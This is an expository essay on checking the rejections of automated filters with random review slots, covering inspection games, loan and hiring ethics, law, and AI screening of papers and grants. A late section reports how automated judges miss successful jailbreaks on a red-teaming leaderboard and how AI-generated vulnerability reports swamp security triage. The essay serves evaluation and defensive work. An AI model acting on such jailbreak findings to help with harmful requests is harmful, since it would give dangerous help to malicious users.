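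An owner who draws by person also has to adjust the propensities. If the system draws a person and then picks one of their rejected items at random, an item from someone with 20 rejected items has one-twentieth the propensity of an item from someone with one, so it should count 20 times as much in an estimate of elusion per item.

A quick check for obvious junk before the draw would also help, but it is another filter, so the owner should occasionally sample what it removes.

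### Random checks that deter cheating

When a filter flags suspicious items, an exploration slot is used to check one that looked safe. A cheat who knows that a tax agency audits only returns with high risk scores can be certain of escaping by keeping his score low. If the agency also audits some returns at random, he risks an audit even with a low score.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) sets out the standard model. A cheat gains *g* but also pays a penalty *p* if an inspector catches them. If the inspector checks a share *y* of cases, a cheat gains *g* − *yp* on average, so cheating loses on average when *y* is above *g*/*p*. For example, if cheating gains $100 and the penalty is $5,000, checking slightly more than 2% of cases is enough to deter it. This assumes that a check always finds the cheating. If checks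 find it only half the time, the inspector has to check twice as many cases.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models applicants who can pass a screen honestly as well as by cheating. In its example, acceptance is worth 1 and being caught cheating is worth −1, so getting caught lowers an applicant's payoff by 2. A rejected applicant can earn a credential, which lowers her payoff by 0.6, or overstate her assets, which lowers it by 0.2 before counting the risk of being caught. If the lender detects 5% of false asset claims, lying lowers her expected payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she lies. If it detects 40%, lying lowers her expected payoff by 1.0, so she earns the credential instead.

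The switch happens at 20%. The lender must also check income, which costs 0.3 to fake, at least 15% of the time, or the applicant will lie about that instead. In this example, checking more often than this deters nobody and leads to more false accusations against honest applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti therefore recommend the lowest rate that deters cheating. They also show that a company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer frequent checks with mild penalties.

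Deterrence can undermine itself if the inspector is free to stop. Suppose a check costs the inspector 1 and catching a cheat is worth 50. Whenever fewer than 2% of people cheat, checking isn't worth the cost, so the inspector checks less and cheating returns. In the standard model, cheating settles at 2% whatever the penalty. (Ishikawa and Fontanari find that high penalties do reduce cheating in simulations of small populations whose members copy whoever is doing better.)

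The solution is to commit to the checks in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector with a limited number of visits to prevent violations such as thefts of nuclear material. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules while visits remain, but can break them freely once the visits run out. An owner should therefore give every item an independent chance of a check, instead of using up a fixed yearly quota that people can count. The owner also shouldn't cancel checks just because they find nothing, since finding nothing may mean the checks are working.

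### Gaming a known filter

Applicants who know exactly how a fixed filter works can change just enough to pass. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies an owner who publishes two filters and picks one at random for each applicant. An applicant who can change enough to fool only one of them passes half the time, which may not be worth the effort. In one artificial example, picking at random reduced the error rate from 43% to 34%.

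In tests on real datasets, mixing filters helped only when gaming them took moderate effort. Applicants can fool both filters if gaming is very easy, and nobody tries if it is very hard. Keeping one fixed filter secret sometimes worked better than mixing, but the advantage disappeared once applicants shared a few results.

Reserving exploration slots doesn't stop applicants from gaming the filter, because the filter stays the same. Someone who can fool it will pass and never enter the rejected pool that the slots sample from. A filter's owner who suspects gaming should also check a random sample of accepted items.

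Applicants can also game the reserve if its selection rule is predictable. They can add unusual details if they know that slots go to unusual items, or aim just below the cut-off if they know that slots go to items in that range. With a uniform random draw, they can improve their chances of getting a slot only by submitting more items.

### People who never apply

A filter can also exclude people by discouraging them from applying. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models a company that screens applicants, then requires those who pass to complete a costly test, such as a trial period. For each group, the company publishes the share of people passing the screen who then get the job. If a job is worth 1 to an applicant and the test costs her 0.7, she applies only if her group's share is at least 70%.

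The researchers simulated these choices using census records with four racial groups. With an ordinary model, an average of 3.0 groups applied, and the model was right about 85% of applicants. With a model trained to anticipate who would apply, accuracy rose to 91%, partly because the model drove people away. An average of only 1.1 groups applied.

A reserve can't detect deserving people who never apply, because they aren't in the rejected pool. In the earlier example, the filter missed 45 of 125 deserving applicants. If another 75 deserving people stayed away because they expected rejection, the process as a whole missed 120 of 200, or 60%. The owner would have to find them in other ways, such as comparing applicants with the population they come from.

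The reserve may even discourage more people from applying. Suppose 80 of every 100 people who pass the screen get the job, and the company adds 10 exploration slots with a 5% success rate. The published combined rate falls from 80% to 73%, and anyone who needs at least 75% stops applying. The company can avoid this by publishing the two rates separately.

When applicants do most of the work before the decision, as with a grant proposal, reserved slots are more likely to attract people. Adda and Ottaviani's *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* shows that noisier reviews draw more applications because weaker candidates have a better chance. In European Research Council data, a one-standard-deviation increase in a field's review noise raised applications by 0.4 standard deviations. Applicants may also put in less work. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies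 of scientific funding competitions* (2018) predicts that a partial lottery would reduce the time researchers waste on proposals but fund less valuable projects on average.

### Objections to exploring on people

Suppose an employer has 100 places and gives five of them to people the filter rejected. The applicants ranked 96th to 100th lose their places, probably to people who will do worse. The employer could reasonably defend slots for people near the cut-off on the grounds that it can't reliably distinguish the 96th applicant from the 106th by score. But a slot filled uniformly at random from the rejected applicants usually goes to someone ranked much lower. Adding five places would be fairer. If the employer can't do that, the five displaced applicants lose out so that it can gather information that helps later ones, and it should keep the number of slots small.

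The person who gets the slot may also be harmed. About two-thirds of Monedo's unscored loans went bad, and the Army's experiment exposed low-scoring cadets to the risk of fatal accidents. One reply is that the filter may be wrong about them and that many rejected people would like the chance. This reply is convincing for a job interview but less so for a large loan. The lender can reduce the harm by making the loan smaller, or by forgiving the debt after recording the default. But if borrowers know in advance that the debt will be forgiven, more of them will default, and the lender will misjudge who would otherwise have repaid.

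Random selection also treats similar people differently, since it may accept one of two applicants with the same score and reject the other. But both had the same chance, and an ordinary cut-off treats people with scores of 49.9 and 50.1 differently every time. Unequal chances of selection are harder to defend, and the owner should be able to justify them by the harm a mistake would do or the value of the information.

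Consent is a harder problem. Meyer (2015) argues that running an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing an untested policy on everyone. People tend to object to the experiment and overlook the untested policy, although both affect people who never agreed to them. This supports a reserve, because the filter is often untested on the people it rejects. But the argument is strongest when nobody knows which option is better, and whoever runs a reserve usually expects the people who get slots to do badly.

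In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues warn that AI systems that run experiments on their own are reaching healthcare and transportation, which people can't easily avoid, and that some common safeguards may not work on these systems. The owner should therefore at least tell applicants about the reserve. If a slot carries a real risk, the owner should also ask for the person's consent before admitting them, and record refusals because those who refuse may differ from those who accept.

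The risks of exploration may fall mostly on one group. If a group makes up 13% of applicants but 30% of rejections, it will get about 30% of uniform slots, and targeted exploration can raise the share further, as UCB did for Black and Hispanic applicants in the hiring study. A larger share helps the group when the slots are interviews, but not when they are loans that people can't repay. The group may gain later from a better filter, though the people who defaulted may not. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) prove that a majority's presence can sometimes worsen a minority's results, and that no algorithm avoids this in every case. The owner should track harms and benefits by group and move to safer slots if one group bears most of the harm.

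### What the law allows

American law doesn't generally forbid random selection, but it restricts who can get an exploration slot and which checks a lender can waive. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, all of which a uniform draw ignores. Lenders must also give rejected applicants the specific reasons, so someone who failed the screen and lost the draw should still learn what lowered their score. Other federal rules require lenders to consider whether a borrower can repay a mortgage or make the minimum payments on a credit card. A lender filling a slot for one of these products can disregard its own score but must still make that check.

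Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Reserving slots for a racial group or using race as an input to a UCB model is therefore legally risky. A draw from all rejected applicants is much safer. A neutral test can also violate Title VII if it disproportionately excludes a group and is not necessary for the job. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue, and either side could use a reserve's results as evidence.

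EU law is stricter about automated decisions and consumer loans. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and often gives them a right to human review. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Adding a random draw doesn't change how these rules apply to people the system still rejects, but review slots fit well with the right to human review.

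Since November 20, 2026, the EU's new consumer credit rules have allowed lenders to make covered loans only when an assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. Monedo's unscored loans in Spain would be hard to make lawfully under these rules. A lender can still use exploration slots for applicants it expects to repay but would otherwise reject for reasons such as low profit.

The EU's AI Act classes most credit scoring and job screening as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them. The act also requires informed consent for many real-world tests of high-risk systems before they go on the market. It is unclear whether a reserve in a system already in use could count as such a test, so an owner should get legal advice on the particular design.

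### Matching the slot to the stakes

The owner can grade a reserve by the worst possible outcome for the person in the slot or anyone else, and by whether the owner could undo it.

| Grade | What a slot gives | Examples | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | A person examines the item | Rejected papers, résumés, unflagged transcripts | Protect privacy and hide the filter's decision |
| Reversible admission | A limited trial | An interview, a small loan, a short work trial | Give notice, cap the loss and provide a way out |
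| Full admission | The whole prize | A job, a large grant, a place on a course | Ask for consent, keep ordinary safety checks and limit the number |
| No random release | Nothing | Unsafe drivers, untested medical devices | Use simulations, expert review or existing records |

The filter's owner should start with the lowest grade of exploration that can show whether a rejection was a mistake. If a careful reader can recognize a good paper, the owner doesn't need to publish rejected papers at random. If only a real outcome can reveal the mistake, as with loan repayment, a small loan may show most of what a large one would.

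Risks to other people call for more caution, because the applicant given the slot can't consent on their behalf. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the risks of exploration to those of releasing an untested system, and cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a woman in Arizona during a test drive in 2018.

Random release is also a poor way to show that a rare disaster won't happen. Ruling out a 0.01% chance of death per item would take about 30,000 releases without a death. If the chance really were 0.01%, those releases would cause three deaths on average.

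## Screening research papers and proposals with AI

An exploration slot for a paper or grant proposal that the filter rejected can be an ordinary expert review, which does little harm if the work is bad. Conferences and funders increasingly need these slots because submissions are growing faster than the supply of reviewers, and some organizations now use AI to set submissions aside.

### Why conferences and funders want a filter

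STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665. If each paper gets three reviews and the 99 committee members write them all, each has to write about 50 reviews, compared with about 24 for 800 papers.

STOC blames AI tools in *Explaining the New Policies*, because they let people solve open problems without understanding them. The committee therefore limited each author to five submissions and required authors to post their papers publicly under their own names and record a video explaining the work. Even with these rules, it received more than the 1,200 to 1,600 submissions it had expected.

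Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, grew from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR now limits authors to 20 papers each, or one if they have never published at a major AI conference. This limit is also a filter, because a newcomer with two good papers has to hold one back, and ICLR never finds out how good that paper was.

Funders face similar pressure. UKRI is changing how it assesses grants to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. Salmon counts eight measures and reports that UKRI promises in its strategy to sharply cut processing times by 2031.

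### What AI is allowed to decide

Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that an AI tool rejected half of the proposals in a British cybersecurity funding call before anyone read them. UKRI funded the call, and an academic network called CRANE ran it. After a backlash, CRANE agreed to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

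That reassessment could measure the tool's elusion (the share of its rejections that were wrong) without sampling error, because people will judge every rejected proposal. It will work only if the assessors don't know which proposals the tool rejected and CRANE publishes the result.

The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona screens biomedical proposals with three algorithms trained on past successful applications. Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that in one round, the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals as having little chance of success. Two people read those 122 and reinstated 46, and the foundation rejected the other 76. Specialists then reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, of which 34 received funding.

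The human check matters, since it reversed 38% of the algorithms' recommendations. But the two readers knew what the algorithms had recommended, and no specialist saw the 76 rejected proposals. If those had been as good as the rest, about four would have deserved funding. Reviewing all 76 would have added 12% to the specialists' work.

*AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, a paper on the "la Caixa" Foundation's pilot, says that the foundation was exploring ways for removed applicants to seek redress. The foundation's 2026 rules for health research allow no appeal against a dismissal at the eligibility stage. That stage probably includes the AI step, which Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz call "content eligibility" in *The experience of "la Caixa" Foundation applying AI tools*.

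Most of the other published rules keep AI out of the decision. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers from asking AI to assess a proposal, or to summarize one so they can avoid reading it in full. The ban applies even to a model running on the reviewer's own computer. Reviewers may use AI to polish their language and look up background. AISTATS, a machine-learning and statistics conference, bans AI-written reviews for 2027.

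STOC lets its 2027 reviewers use language models if the authors consent, but holds the reviewers responsible for every decision. For its 2026 edition, it offered authors AI feedback on their mathematics and didn't pass the feedback to the committee.

AI is already common in reviewing. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) cites an estimate that about 21% of the official reviews for ICLR 2026 were written entirely by AI. It also notes that some journals and funding agencies restrict the use of AI in reviewing.

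No conference or funder appears to have reported sending a random sample of AI-rejected submissions through full review. The available evidence on errors comes from studies comparing AI scores with earlier human decisions.

### An AI score tested on ICLR papers

Georgantas tested AIPR, a commercial tool that prompts a language model to score a paper from 0 to 100, on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR publishes its rejected papers as well as its accepted ones. It had rejected 150 of the submissions, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 50 as orals, the talks it reserves for its best papers. The decisions came out after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized them.

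Georgantas founded and runs AIPR, so has an interest in a good result. But Georgantas published the study's hypotheses before comparing any score with a decision, and released the scores and analysis code.

The score's AUC, the chance that a random accepted paper outscored a random rejected one, was 0.82 with a cheap model, GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.87 with the stronger GPT-5.4, tested on 100 of the papers. A one-paragraph prompt asking GPT-5.4 how good each paper was gave 0.80, and the difference was not statistically significant. A conference could therefore build a similar filter easily, though the one-paragraph prompt gave less consistent scores when Georgantas repeated it.

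The table shows the cheap model's results, with counts worked out from the published percentages.

| AIPR score | Papers | Rejected by ICLR | Accepted by ICLR | Orals among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 to 63 | 59 | 53 | 6 | 2 |
| 64 to 66 | 52 | 40 | 12 | 2 |
| 67 to 69 | 56 | 25 | 31 | 9 |
| 70 to 71 | 49 | 17 | 32 | 9 |
| 72 to 81 | 84 | 15 | 69 | 28 |

If ICLR had automatically rejected every paper that scored 63 or less, it would have lost 6 of the 150 accepted papers in the sample (4%), including two orals. ICLR 2026 accepted about 27% of its 13,718 eligible submissions, so across the whole conference the same rule would have rejected roughly 150 papers that were accepted. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 55 to 320.

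Raising the cut-off to 66 would have removed almost half of all submissions, about the share that CRANE's tool rejected. These would have included 12% of accepted papers, or about 450.

The stronger model did better at the bottom of the range. ICLR had rejected all 15 of the papers that this model scored lowest, though with so few papers the true rejection rate could be as low as 80%. Only 59% of the papers in the cheap model's lowest fifth were also in the stronger model's lowest fifth, so many authors' results would depend on which model the conference used.

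Georgantas also read the reviews of two orals that GPT-5.4 had underrated, with scores of 74 and 75. AIPR criticized one for making broad claims with a theory that left out part of how models are trained. One human reviewer also found the theory "a bit specious", but gave the paper a 10. Georgantas concludes that AIPR undervalues strong papers with real but forgivable flaws.

Georgantas argues that the only harm in underrating a good paper is that a person has to take a second look. This is true if people read every low-scoring paper, as Georgantas recommends. If the conference rejects those papers automatically, nobody takes the second look.

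AI scores have matched reviewers less well on grant proposals. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best model's rankings correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. Its correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, not far below the 0.24 between one reviewer and another. Its correlation with members of the final panel was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between one panelist and another.

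Yusuf suggests such scores might help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, but a correlation of 0.26 is a poor basis for that. If the scores are normally distributed, about one in ten of the proposals in the model's lowest fifth would be in the reviewers' top fifth, compared with one in five if the proposals were picked at random. These were fairly small models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

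### Finding planted errors

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested twelve AI reviewing systems on planted errors instead of relying on reviewers' opinions. They used AI to insert 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in the mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency of the text. The researchers had built one of the systems, Skepthical, themselves.

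The systems found between 1% and 81% of the errors. With the same one-sentence prompt on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61%, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With a much longer prompt, Gemini found 37%. An organization that says it screens papers with AI has therefore said little about how good the screening is.

Screening can fail by missing an error and letting a bad paper through, or by raising a false alarm that can lead to a wrong rejection. On copies without planted errors, fewer than 10% of most systems' criticisms were clearly false. But among the leading systems, 30% of criticisms of the mathematics were false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers. A conference shouldn't reject a paper over an alleged mathematical error until somebody has checked that the error is real.

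Adding a second system can catch many of the errors the first one misses. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 80% of the numerical errors, and the coding agent Claude Code, given the longer prompt, found 91%. Their successes were almost independent, so together they would have missed only about 2%. But they would still have missed about 40% of the citation errors.

Because AI reviewers' overall scores agree with one another more than with people's, a second AI system is probably more useful for catching specific errors than for judging a paper's merit. Zubeldia and colleagues didn't test whether the systems could recognize new or important work, which conference organizers most want to avoid rejecting.

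### Mistakes that reviewers and models share

Suppose 100 submissions use an unfamiliar method, 30 of them are good, and reviewers reject all 100. A model that also rejects all 100 agrees with the reviewers every time. A better model that accepts only the 30 good ones agrees 70% of the time. Scoring models by their agreement with past decisions therefore can't reveal mistakes that a model shares with the reviewers, and it gives a lower score to a model that corrects them.

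The "la Caixa" Foundation's algorithms carry this risk because they learned from successful applications. If past reviewers undervalued a kind of project, the algorithms have few examples of it succeeding. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe how this can happen without prejudice. A researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no industry partner. A rival who studies a widely used English-language system already has data, measures and preliminary results, so reviewers can reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. If they do so every year, the lack of earlier research keeps the smaller language poorly studied.

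AI-written reviews make the comparison even less informative. If AI wrote a fifth of ICLR's reviews, some of the agreement Georgantas measured may be between two AI systems.

Reviewers' decisions are also noisy. The NeurIPS conference tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. In 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. According to Georgantas, the two experiments show that reviewers reliably reject weak papers but rank strong ones poorly.

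This noise affects how an owner should interpret elusion. If two committees each accept 25% of papers and half of their choices are the same, the second accepts 12.5% of all papers from among the 75% that the first rejected. That is about 17% of the first committee's rejections, so ordinary human review has an elusion of about 17% by this standard. An AI filter that removes only the weakest papers could have an elusion of 5% and still be worse than people at the same job, because committees disagree less about those papers.

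### Ranking research ideas

AI can generate far more research ideas than anyone can try, so a laboratory might use a model to rank them and discard most. The experiment by Si and colleagues suggests that scores for written ideas poorly predict which ones will work. As described earlier, reviewers preferred the language model's ideas as written proposals, but that lead disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

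The researchers got their ideas at random, so the change is unlikely to have come from better researchers choosing the experts' ideas. A model trained to predict the early scores would have favored the language model's ideas and appeared accurate until someone carried out the ideas. A model may also have its own preference for AI-written proposals, as the AI reviewers described earlier did.

The experiment didn't follow up ideas that a ranking had discarded, so it can't show how many good ones a ranking misses. To find out, a laboratory would have to carry out a random sample of the discarded ideas. To rule out an elusion of 10%, it would have to test 29 of them and find no successes, which would cost about $77,000 at the $2,660 per project that Si and colleagues paid. AI agents could make this much cheaper if they can do the experiments reliably. The laboratory should use the same agents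 to test the ideas the ranking selected, so that a weak agent doesn't make the discarded ones look worse by comparison.

### A reserve for a conference

Suppose a conference receives 1,500 submissions and uses an AI score to reject 600. The organizers draw 60 of the 600 uniformly at random and mix them with the 900 that passed for full review. Reviewers don't see the AI scores or know which papers were among the 60.

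If the reviewers accept three of the 60, the estimated elusion is 5%, or about 30 papers, with a 95% range of roughly 6 to 83. If they also accept 375 of the other 900, the filter has missed about 30 of 405 acceptable papers, or 7%, with a range of about 2% to 18%. This would show that the filter isn't rejecting most of the acceptable papers, but the range is too wide to show whether its losses are trivial or serious.

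Repeating the test would narrow the range. If the conference used 60 slots in each of three years and accepted nine papers in total, the range would be about 14 to 56 papers a year. This assumes the conference kept the same model and prompt, which is unlikely when better models appear every few months. The organizers could instead use more slots in the first year with a new model.

The time the filter saves can go toward reviewing the reserved papers. At three reviews per paper, rejecting 600 papers saves 1,800 reviews, and the reserve uses 180 of them. If volunteers are scarce, the conference could ask authors to help, since 180 reviews is about one for every eight submissions. AISTATS already has authors review for it, and doesn't show them the reviews of their own papers until they finish. The conference could also pay reviewers. At the $50 per review that Si and colleagues paid, 180 reviews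 would cost $9,000, though reviewing a long theory paper would deserve more.

The filter may not have been wrong about the three accepted papers. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of bad papers, they would accept about three of the 60 even if all 60 were bad. The organizers should therefore send the three to new reviewers, along with a few borderline papers from the other 900 so that the new reviewers can't tell why they were asked.

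A fairer test of the filter would also give a second review to 60 of the papers that human reviewers rejected. If the second reviewers accept more of these than of the filter's rejections, the human reviewers may be less reliable than the filter. This comparison requires another 180 reviews. The conference should compare papers of similar quality where it can, since people mostly judge the papers that the filter rated higher.

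A funder may need a measure other than funding decisions, because funding can be too rare to be useful. The "la Caixa" Foundation funded about 5% of the proposals that reached its specialists. If it sent them 25 of its 76 rejected proposals, and those were as good as the others, there would be a 25% chance that none won funding. The foundation could instead count how many of the 25 received an average score as good as the top third of ordinary proposals. If the rejected proposals were equally good, about eight should reach that level, so even a small sample would be informative.

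### Papers that the score undervalues

A uniform sample of 60 will contain few papers of any unusual kind, so the organizers could add some targeted slots and use the scoring formula to decide where to put them. AIPR gives novelty and applicability a weight of 4 each, rigor 2, clarity 1 and citations 0.5, and divides the weighted total by 11.5.

| | Novelty | Applicability | Rigor | Clarity | Citations | Overall score |
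|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful negative result | 45 | 50 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 62 |
| New idea with weak evidence | 75 | 75 | 55 | 65 | 100 | 72 |

These two papers are invented. Both get 100 for citations because a technical fault gave every paper in the study that score. The careful paper would have been in the lowest group in Georgantas's sample, and the weaker one in the highest. A conference that values negative results could give ten slots to the rejected papers with the best rigor scores. It would only need a model that gives each score separately.

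Unfamiliar methods are harder to find this way, because the model may score them badly on everything. In Georgantas's sample, the novelty score was the least useful of the four working scores for predicting ICLR's decisions. The organizers could look for rejected papers that cite little of the conference's usual literature, or ask each committee member to pick one from a list of rejected titles and abstracts. They could also let authors label a paper as a negative result or a new method. Authors would soon add the label if it helped, so the organizers should draw at random from the labeled papers and have someone check that the labels are accurate.

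An ordinary review may also reject the kind of project that Trattner and LaRosa describe, because the proposal is less ready by the usual criteria. The funder could ask reviewers to judge the research question separately from the preparation, and offer the best of these projects a year of funding to build the missing dataset.

### Waiting for later results

A paper's later history can reveal mistakes by reviewers as well as by the filter. Another team may repeat an experiment, find an error in a proof or build on a method that reviewers disliked. Under STOC's new rules, all 1,665 submissions are public, so anyone can track the rejected ones. ICLR's rejected papers are public too.

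Citations are a poor measure of whether the filter rejected a good paper. Acceptance at a famous conference brings a paper more readers, so a rejected paper of equal quality will probably collect fewer citations. Later acceptance by another conference is a more useful measure, but authors often improve a paper before resubmitting it. If 40 of the 600 AI-rejected papers later appear at an equally selective conference, some may have become good only after the rejection. The count will also miss papers that deserved to pass but were never published because their authors gave up.

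The organizers can partly solve this problem by asking independent experts, three years later, to judge the original version of each of the 60 papers in the reserve. The experts would know which claims had held up, but shouldn't know what the AI or the first reviewers had decided. The conference will have replaced the model by then, so the experts' judgments won't be much help in evaluating the filter in use at that point. But they will show how often the blinded reviewers were right, which the conference can use to correct its newer estimates.

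## Sorting red-team findings and vulnerability reports

Red-teamers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses before someone malicious does. Security researchers do the same for ordinary software, and many companies pay for their reports through bug-bounty programs. AI now does much of the attacking and searching, and it produces more findings than experts can read. Automated judges and triage agents therefore sort the findings, and each sorting step can mistakenly discard a real one.

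| Step | Wrong rejection |
|---|---|
| Limit submissions | A researcher who has found a real flaw can't report it |
| Merge duplicates | Two different flaws look alike, and the owner fixes only one |
| Decide whether an attack worked | The judge scores a harmful response as harmless |
| Score severity | A serious flaw gets a low score and waits behind trivial ones |
| Close the rest | An agent or employee dismisses a real flaw as spam, out of scope or intended behavior |

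*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes losses at two of these steps. The system lost one real flaw when it merged its findings, and an automated judge wrongly rejected two others. Two security researchers also labeled 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two.

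### An automated judge of jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading AI models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model help with something it should refuse. An automated judge scored each response on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how much harmful content it contained from a prepared list. A response counted as a successful attack only if it passed all three tests. This keeps false alarms rare, but the judge can wrongly reject a real success on any of the three.

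Red-teamers at FAR.AI, the research organization behind the leaderboard, labeled 600 responses by hand and disagreed with the judge on 84. The judge had rejected 74 responses that a person called successful attacks and accepted 10 that a person called failures. Reviewers then labeled those 84 again without seeing either verdict. They confirmed 58 of the 74 apparent misses, but sided with the judge on the other 16 and on two of the 10 apparent false alarms.

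| Domain | Successful attacks | Missed by the judge | Miss rate | Failed attacks wrongly counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 60 | 20 | 33% | 0% |
| Chemical | 42 | 8 | 19% | 7.6% |
| Cyber | 44 | 5 | 11% | 0% |
| Explosives | 52 | 14 | 27% | 1.2% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 48 | 11 | 23% | 2.2% |
| All | 246 | 58 | 24% | 2.3% |

The samples are small, so the miss rate for biology could be anywhere from 23% to 46%, and for cyber from 5% to 24%.

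These misses matter because the leaderboard counts a jailbreak as "universal" only if it works on at least 75% of a domain's requests. If the judge misses a third of successes in biology, a jailbreak that works 90% of the time will appear to work 60% of the time. A random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four main models, and the judge's misses may be part of the reason. But the judge can't miss a third of successes for every jailbreak, because some passed the 75% bar in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

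Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't affect the comparison between models. The judge's miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were indeed similar, at 23% and 25%. But the final labels included no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so they can't show how often the judge misses successful attacks on well-defended models.

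The overall miss rate could also be much higher than 24%. For Grok and Gemini, the researchers balanced the sample between responses the judge had accepted and rejected. Of the 206 rejected responses in the final count, 58 were successful attacks, an elusion of 28%. If the judge rejected 80% of all responses to these attacks and elusion stayed at 28%, it would miss about 54% of successful attacks. The owner of such a judge should weight the sample to match the true mix of verdicts.

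*SynChain* (2026) checked its judge on 100 records of attacks on AI agents, chosen at random regardless of the judge's verdict. Compared with labels from people who couldn't see the verdicts, the judge had four false alarms and no misses, though a sample this small could still hide a miss rate of 5% or more.

### Errors that re-checking disagreements can't find

FAR.AI's second review covered only the 84 responses already counted as the judge's errors and left the other 516 labels unchanged. Each changed label removed an error, so the review could only lower the judge's error count, which fell to 66.

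In 330 of those 516 cases, the judge and the first labeler both called the attack a failure. If both overlooked harmful content in a long technical answer, nobody checked that answer again. The first labelers did make such mistakes. The two overturned false alarms were successful attacks that a person had missed.

FAR.AI could test for shared errors by drawing some of the 330 at random and having new reviewers label them blind. If 5% turned out to be successful attacks, the judge's miss rate would rise from 24% to 28%. Finding no successes in a draw of 60 would limit the share to about 5%. FAR.AI already has some useful data from a second person who independently labeled 120 of the 600 responses, but it used those labels only to measure how often people agreed.

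Comparing several judges is a good way to choose targeted slots. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight judges on 1,040 responses that people had also labeled. All eight judges rejected 918 responses and accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successful attacks, so a reviewer who read only those 112 would find 81% of the successes by reading 11% of the responses. At most nine successes were among the 918 responses that every judge rejected, but an owner without human labels for those responses wouldn't know that. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) similarly uses disagreement between two judges to find the kinds of attack they score unreliably.

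In the study of eight judges, the measured attack success rate also depended heavily on the cut-off. One judge scored responses from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, close to the human figure, but counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Published error rates need careful reading too. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that its judge "misses 1 in 10 violations", but this figure is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses in a random sample, including harmless ones. The paper's other figures imply that the judge missed about 13% of violations, and that about 29% of the responses it passed as safe were violations.

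### The surge in vulnerability reports

Security teams have the same problem with reports from outside. The curl project maintains a widely used tool for transferring data. Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that it received three or four security reports a week that year. Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026, describes a stretch with about 10 new reports a day.

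Many of the new reports are good, so maintainers can't ignore them. In November 2026, curl received 45 findings from a scanning program run by the AI company Anthropic. Stenberg reports on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that about 11% were confirmed vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. One was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability that the finding described.

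*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) describes a talk about Microsoft's queue of vulnerability reports, which now receives about 10,000 a month, ten times as many as before. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw doesn't exist, so even at 24%, these reports take at least 2,400 hours a month, the work of about 15 full-time engineers.

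Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty on October 1. In Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a Node.js triager now demands much stronger evidence and would rather push back too hard than accept another false report. Ellis, who helped build the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, argues the opposite, because a false report takes up an hour, while a wrong rejection leaves the flaw in place and may drive away the person who found it.

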